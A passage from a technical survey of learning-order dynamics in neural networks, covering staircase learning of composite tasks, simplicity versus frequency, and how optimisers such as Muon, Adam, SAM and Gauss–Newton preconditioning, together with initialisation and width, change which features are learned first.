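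In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it came before one part, and in three it came before both. Although this order fits a staircase, much of it follows from how the tasks are scored. If a model carries out two steps independently, each must succeed about 89% of the time for the combination to succeed 80% of the time. The combination would then come last even if knowing the parts did not speed up learning it. A test of the staircase would have to give one model early practice on the parts and check whether it then learns the combination from fewer examples than a model without that practice.

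The 22 exceptions show that models do not always need the steps that people regard as parts of a task. All three cases in which models learned the combination before either part involved finding the first letter of a word. The simple version of that task may have been harder to pose in a prompt, or the models may have solved the combination in another way.

Liu and colleagues also used tasks that produce similar activity inside the model to predict how accuracy on a combined task would develop. With other combined tasks available, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation. With only simple tasks available, the average error grew by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Combining steps therefore seems to require learning that the simple tasks don't capture.

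### The same order from different mechanisms

Several of the solved models predict that a network will learn bigrams before longer patterns, including the single neuron with small weights, the fixed kernel and the linear network with a hidden layer. Observing this order in a transformer therefore cannot show which of their mechanisms is responsible.

Increasing a pattern's effect on the output would help to distinguish the linear-network explanation from the kernel one, because it speeds up learning in the two-layer linear network but not in a fixed kernel. The n-gram studies instead compared models that differed in size, architecture, data, random seed and warm-up. These comparisons show how widespread the learning order is, but none isolates its cause. None of the studies calculated in advance the step at which a language model would move from unigrams to bigrams, although the mode equation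 allows this kind of prediction for a linear network.

### Simple patterns or frequent ones

The order may also come from frequency rather than simplicity. As Biderman and colleagues suggest, networks may just favour frequent patterns, many of which happen to be simple. For example, the n-gram "the dog barked" can't occur more often than "the dog", so a model that learned purely by frequency would also tend to learn short n-grams before the longer ones that contain them.

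Under the mode equation, a network learns rarer items more slowly, so the disagreement is over whether complexity still matters when frequency is equal. It does in artificial tasks, where Abbe and colleagues' network learned products of few bits before products of many, even though every example contained every product. For natural text, nobody has measured how much frequency and complexity each contribute to the order of learning.

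An experiment could separate the effect of a rule's simplicity from the effect of how often it applies by varying the two independently. Suppose a transformer reads strings of 50 random bits, each followed by marker A or marker B. After A, the next token repeats the bit at one fixed position, and after B, it gives the parity of the bits at three fixed positions. Learning either rule reduces the loss by one bit each time the rule applies. The experimenter would then vary how often each marker appears.

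Such a test needs a definition of frequency, because the simple rule has two cases to learn and the parity rule has eight. If the markers are equally common, each case of the parity rule appears a quarter as often as each case of the simple one. To make the individual cases equally frequent, the parity rule's marker would have to appear four times as often as the simple rule's. If frequency is all that matters, the network should then learn both rules at about the same time. If it still learns the simple rule first, complexity has an effect of its own, which could be measured by making the parity rule more common until the learning times match. Learning times for strings of 50 bits suggest that a fixed ReLU kernel would need a ratio of roughly 12,000 to 1. A transformer that learns features might need a much smaller one.

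An easier test could use existing checkpoints. Some four-word phrases, such as "at the end of", are more common than most two-word phrases. Researchers could match short and long patterns for frequency and check whether models still learn the short ones first. This would be less conclusive than a controlled experiment, because common phrases differ from rare ones in other ways too.

Biderman and colleagues cite no controlled test of their suggestion, and none of these language studies includes one. Rende and colleagues controlled the order of the interactions in their artificial sequences but did not equalise the strength or frequency of the lower-order patterns those interactions produced.

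## Optimisers, initialisation and width in practice: when the order changes

Most of the derived orders assume plain gradient descent with very small steps, and many also assume small starting weights. Developers rarely train large transformers that way. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) note that instabilities still make plain SGD unusable at large scale. Developers usually use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. Muon, a newer alternative, rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole. Both change how fast a network learns its strong modes relative to its weak ones.

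### Muon gives every mode the same speed

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient matrix $G$ from a weight matrix $W$. If the singular value decomposition of $G$ is $\sum_i g_i\,p_iq_i^{T}$, Muon aims to set every non-zero singular value $g_i$ to 1:

$$W \;\leftarrow\; W - \eta\sum_i p_iq_i^{T},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, Muon applies this to a running average of recent gradients and computes the result only approximately. The theory studies spectral gradient descent, which uses the current gradient and the exact decomposition.

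In a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and aligned starting weights, the two lengths $a$ and $b$ of each mode now grow at speed 1 until their product reaches the mode strength $s$. From a start near zero, the learned strength is

$$u(t) = \min(t^2,\,s),$$

so the network finishes a mode at time $\sqrt s$, and the weakest mode finishes first. For modes of strength 3 and 1, with plain gradient descent starting from 0.001, the times are as follows.

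| | Plain gradient descent | Spectral gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong mode half learned at | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Weak mode half learned at | 3.45 | 0.71 |
| Weak mode's progress when the strong one is half learned | 1.4% | 100% |

The time units differ between the columns, so times can only be compared within a column. The plateaus also disappear with spectral steps, which keep their full size near a saddle point, where the gradient is small and plain gradient descent slows down. The starting scale therefore hardly matters. Starting at 0.001 instead of zero saves only 0.03 units of time.

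More layers bring the modes' finishing times closer together. With three layers, the strength grows as $t^3$, and the strong mode takes 1.44 times as long as the weak one, compared with 1.73 times for two layers. Under plain gradient descent, adding layers moves the finishing times further apart instead.

In linear attention, spectral gradient descent still learns high-variance input directions first, but the learning times differ less than under plain gradient descent. With long prompts, it learns a direction of variance $\lambda$ in a time proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$, so a direction of variance 0.1 takes 1.6 times as long as one of variance 0.4. Under plain gradient descent, it takes 16 times as long. The derivation assumes that each head starts aligned with one direction. Spectral gradient descent doesn't produce this alignment, because it grows the key and query vectors equally in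 all directions. In simulations without the assumption, all heads still learned together. With 20 heads and two directions to learn, Muon used all the heads, while plain gradient descent used only as many as were needed.

### What a network can lose with the order

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for tasks where learning everything at once does harm. In one, each image of a handwritten digit included a bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. They trained a small convolutional network with either SGD or Muon, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel and digit disagreed. The SGD network relied on the digit alone for longer during training. At the end of training, when the two features disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. A linear classifier could read both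 features from either network's last hidden layer, so both networks had learned both features but weighted them differently.

A second task had seven input domains and seven output domains, connected through one shared linear layer. Each input domain represented the same four items with its own set of vectors, and the correct output depended only on the item. Training covered 14 of the 49 domain pairs. With SGD, the network gave correct outputs for all 49, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the minimum for four unrelated items. With spectral gradient descent, the network fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly but failed on most of the others.

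Earlier theory explains the difference. Under plain gradient descent, a representation that serves many pairs of domains receives gradient from all of them, so it grows faster than one that serves only a single pair. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage because it discards the size of the gradient.

The third experiment trained a transformer with two softmax attention layers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in fixed steps. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test sequences used a step of −2. The transformer predicted the test sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2 when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW. The contrast between SGD and Muon persisted with more heads and with a different step left out.

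This last result doesn't carry over easily to full transformers. The model had no feedforward blocks or layer normalisation, and it used squared loss. Adding either component, switching to cross-entropy, or giving each head fewer key-query pairs made SGD fail on the unseen step too. Muon failed even with a single head per layer, so spreading the task over several heads can't be the whole explanation. AdamW did better on the unseen step when the researchers switched on the weights gradually, head by head. This supports the importance of order, although success varied widely with the learning rate.

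The question matters in practice because large models now use Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues name DeepSeek-V4 and the small open model NanoChat as examples. They also cite a report on GLM-5 in which applying Muon to each attention head separately worked better than applying it to all heads together. None of the experiments above involved a model as large as DeepSeek-V4 or GLM-5.

### When learning evenly helps

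*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing case using rare classes. It analyses a single linear layer that classifies inputs scattered around one centre per class. Plain gradient descent learns the weights for frequent classes faster, as it does with items of unequal frequency. In one example with class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, plain gradient descent has learned 70% of the weight for the rarest class by the time it has learned 90% for the most common. Spectral gradient descent has fully learned the weight for the rarest class when it has learned 77% for the most common. Both methods end at the same solution, so rare classes benefit from spectral gradient descent only if training stops early.

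Experiments with non-linear networks give similar results. On versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 where some classes had 20 times as many images as others, Muon gave higher accuracy on the rare classes than two comparison methods, especially early in training. In another test, 99% of the training images of each digit had the same colour. With Muon, accuracy improved sooner on digits in the unusual colour, which a network can classify correctly only by shape.

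The evidence for Adam comes from ReLU networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies data in which one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above and one below. The best boundary bends around the single cluster. Under plain gradient descent, every hidden unit provably turns towards the horizontal axis, which gives a straight boundary. When Adam is simplified to use only the sign of the gradient, each coordinate of a unit's weights moves at the same speed however small its gradient is. Units for the second class then settle along the two diagonals and produce a bent boundary, which has a lower test error than the straight one under some conditions on the clusters.

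The theorems assume fixed output weights, a simplified loss and unlimited data. The result depends on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the inputs changes the signs of the gradient's entries. But Adam also did better than SGD on several real datasets with misleading features, including photographs of birds whose background usually matches the species. Vasudeva and colleagues do not recommend Adam in general, since a bias toward simple features can help when the test data resemble the training data.

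### The strength of the useful feature decides

The two sets of experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the coloured digits, the strongest components of the images encoded colour and weaker ones encoded shape, so a network that learns strong components first learns the shortcut first. In the task with the bright pixel, the digit was the stronger feature and the pixel was the shortcut. SGD did better than Muon on this task, but Muon did better when Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter.

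The two-mode example reproduces the switch. Suppose one mode is a useful feature, the other is a shortcut, and training stops when plain gradient descent has learned 90% of the strong mode. The strong mode then accounts for 99% of the total learned strength, which is ideal if it is the useful feature and very bad if it is the shortcut. Under spectral gradient descent, each mode accounts for half of the total until the weak one is fully learned, regardless of which is useful. If training runs to completion, the strong mode accounts for 75% of the total under both methods.

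Spectral gradient descent thus limits the damage when the shortcut is strong but gives up some protection when the shortcut is weak. Choosing between the methods requires knowing which feature is stronger, and nobody has a general way to measure this in advance for text.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Another optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), first moves the weights a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* derives its effect on linear attention early in training. If a head of size $v$ is learning an input direction of variance $\lambda$, then

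$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2v^2 - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\,\lambda^2v .$$

Without the last term, this is the equation for plain gradient descent. The paper proves that SAM makes the learning times of different directions more even, but in this equation the effect is tiny because both terms contain the same factor $\lambda^2$. For example, if two directions have variances 0.4 and 0.1 and each head starts at 0.01, the weaker direction takes 16.09 times as long as the stronger one to reach half its final size under plain gradient descent, and 16.06 times as long under SAM with half the largest $\rho$ that the theorem allows. The paper's simulations show visibly more even drops in the loss, so most of that effect must come from something outside the early-training equation.

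The researchers then tried to get a similar benefit without SAM, which took about six times as long as AdamW in their tests. They briefly trained a 70-million-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems and marked the 38% of examples on which its loss stayed high. Repeating those examples while fine-tuning four larger models, of 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, raised accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms. Repeating the same number of random examples made little difference, and repeating easy ones lowered accuracy.

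These controls show that the choice of examples matters, but not that the hard examples contain complex features, since an example can also be hard because its topic is rare. The models fine-tuned with Muon also improved. If Muon already makes models learn features evenly, as it does in the solved models, they should have had less to gain from more even learning.

### Preconditioning and spectral bias

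Spectral bias has its own remedy. In the lazy regime, the error along a kernel eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays at the rate $\lambda$. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, study methods that multiply the gradient by an approximate inverse of the loss's curvature. With the Levenberg–Marquardt method, the rate becomes

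$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that keeps the inverse stable. For the ReLU kernel on a circle, this reduces the 93-fold difference in speed between waves of frequency 2 and 10 to about 9-fold with $\mu = 0.01$ and about 2-fold with $\mu = 0.001$. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the method becomes Gauss–Newton, which learns all components at the same rate except those with eigenvalues too small to invert reliably.

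A small network fitted to a sum of three sine waves followed these predictions at first. With Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies shrank at nearly the same rate. Once the network left the lazy regime, preconditioning lost its advantage.

Jiang and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Preconditioning shortened the delay but often lowered final accuracy. A two-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic reached 45% on held-out examples with a Gauss–Newton method and 100% with Adam. Switching to Adam partway through restored full accuracy.

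They attribute the lower accuracy to preconditioned training staying close to the lazy regime. When the labels are noisy, accuracy may also fall because a method that fits every component at once can't exclude the noise by stopping early. Plain gradient descent fits the components with small eigenvalues late, and in the proton example those components carried mostly noise.

### Initial scale and width

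The initial weights and the width affect the order mainly by determining whether a network is in the lazy or the rich regime. In the standard scaling, the output weights of a network with $m$ units per layer start at about $1/\sqrt m$. The NTK scaling starts them at about 1 and divides the output by $\sqrt m$, which gives the same output. Wide networks become lazy under both scalings, because each unit needs to change very little to fit the data. At a width of 10,000, a change of about 1% in each activation of the last hidden layer is enough.

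The maximal-update scaling starts the output weights at about $1/m$ instead, so the activities have to change substantially at any width and the network keeps learning features. It also requires a suitable learning rate for each layer. With Adam, for example, the learning rate for the hidden matrices must shrink as $1/m$, because $m$ incoming weights that each move by $\eta$ can shift a unit's input by about $m\eta$.

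Learning rates matter at a fixed width too. In the one-unit network $a\,(w\cdot x)$ studied by Kunin and colleagues, gradient flow keeps the quantity

$$\delta = \eta_w a^2 - \eta_a|w|^2$$

constant, where $\eta_w$ and $\eta_a$ are the learning rates of the two layers. Two layers of equal size with unequal learning rates are therefore unbalanced, just as unequal layers with equal rates are. In non-linear networks, starts that let the earlier layers learn faster also reduced the number of examples needed to learn hierarchical data and shortened grokking on modular arithmetic.

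It is therefore hard to infer the regime of a real pretraining run from its published settings. The scaling rules describe the limit as width grows, and a model of finite width can leave the lazy regime under any of them if it trains long enough or with large enough steps. A more direct test is to compare the kernel at two points in training. Kunin and colleagues use one minus the cosine similarity between the two kernel matrices, which is near 0 in the lazy regime. This measure ignores the kernel's overall size, which is useful because doubling the kernel makes the network learn faster but doesn't change the order in which it learns.

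The kernels of Nikolaou and colleagues' small language models grew during training, which is evidence of feature learning. But the saddle-to-saddle theories require training to start near a saddle point, and kernel growth doesn't show that it did.

### Fine-tuning as kernel learning

A pretrained model needs only small changes to learn a related task, so fine-tuning is a more natural place to look for lazy training. Malladi and colleagues proposed this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023) to explain why a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can learn from a few dozen examples without overfitting badly. They extended the kernel equations to Adam and tested them on 14 language tasks. Training often behaved like a fixed kernel when they posed the task as filling in a missing word, which resembles the model's pretraining task.

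If this account holds, fine-tuning has no saddle-to-saddle stages. The model first learns whatever has large eigenvalues under the pretrained kernel, so the order of learning depends more on pretraining than on the complexity of the new task. The 2023 experiments can't establish this for much larger models that generate long answers. The gains from repeating hard examples don't settle it either, because repetition gives an example more weight in the loss, which speeds up its learning whether the kernel is fixed or changing. A stricter test would repeat Chiefa and colleagues' frozen-kernel comparison with the kernel taken from the pretrained weights.

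### Finite steps, other losses, normalisation and fresh data

*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* shows that two-layer linear networks still learn modes one at a time with finite gradient descent steps, if the steps and starting weights are small enough. Spectral gradient descent is more sensitive to step size because its steps don't shrink as the error does. With a learning rate of 0.01, a mode of strength 3 that has already been learned keeps jumping by about 0.035 around its correct value. Momentum did not remove these oscillations in simulations by Dragutinović and colleagues.

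The analysis of the earliest phase of training carries over from squared loss to cross-entropy, because the two losses have similar gradients while the outputs are near zero. Theory also covers the end of training for linear classifiers that can separate the classes perfectly. Their weights grow without limit, and the direction of the weights approaches the one with the largest margin for weights of a given size. Vasudeva and colleagues summarise how the measure of size depends on the optimiser. It is the overall length for plain gradient descent, the largest entry for Adam, and the largest singular value for the spectral method. Neither result gives the order of the stages between the start and end of training.

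The effect of normalisation layers depends on their position. If layer normalisation comes directly after a weight matrix, making the matrix ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged and makes the gradient ten times larger. One step then changes the matrix 100 times as much relative to its size. Small weights in such a matrix do not put the network near a saddle point, so they are no reason to expect a plateau. Many transformers instead normalise the input to each block, so the size of the block's weights still matters and the saddle at zero can remain. The solved models leave out normalisation layers, and the effect of these layers on the later stages is unknown.

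Fresh training data is the assumption that language models come closest to meeting, because pretraining repeats most text far less often than image training repeats images. The results on staircases and leaps also assume fresh data, but they require independent inputs too, which text does not have. Repeating examples can help two-layer networks find some directions faster, but it is unknown whether this also changes the order in which a transformer learns from text.
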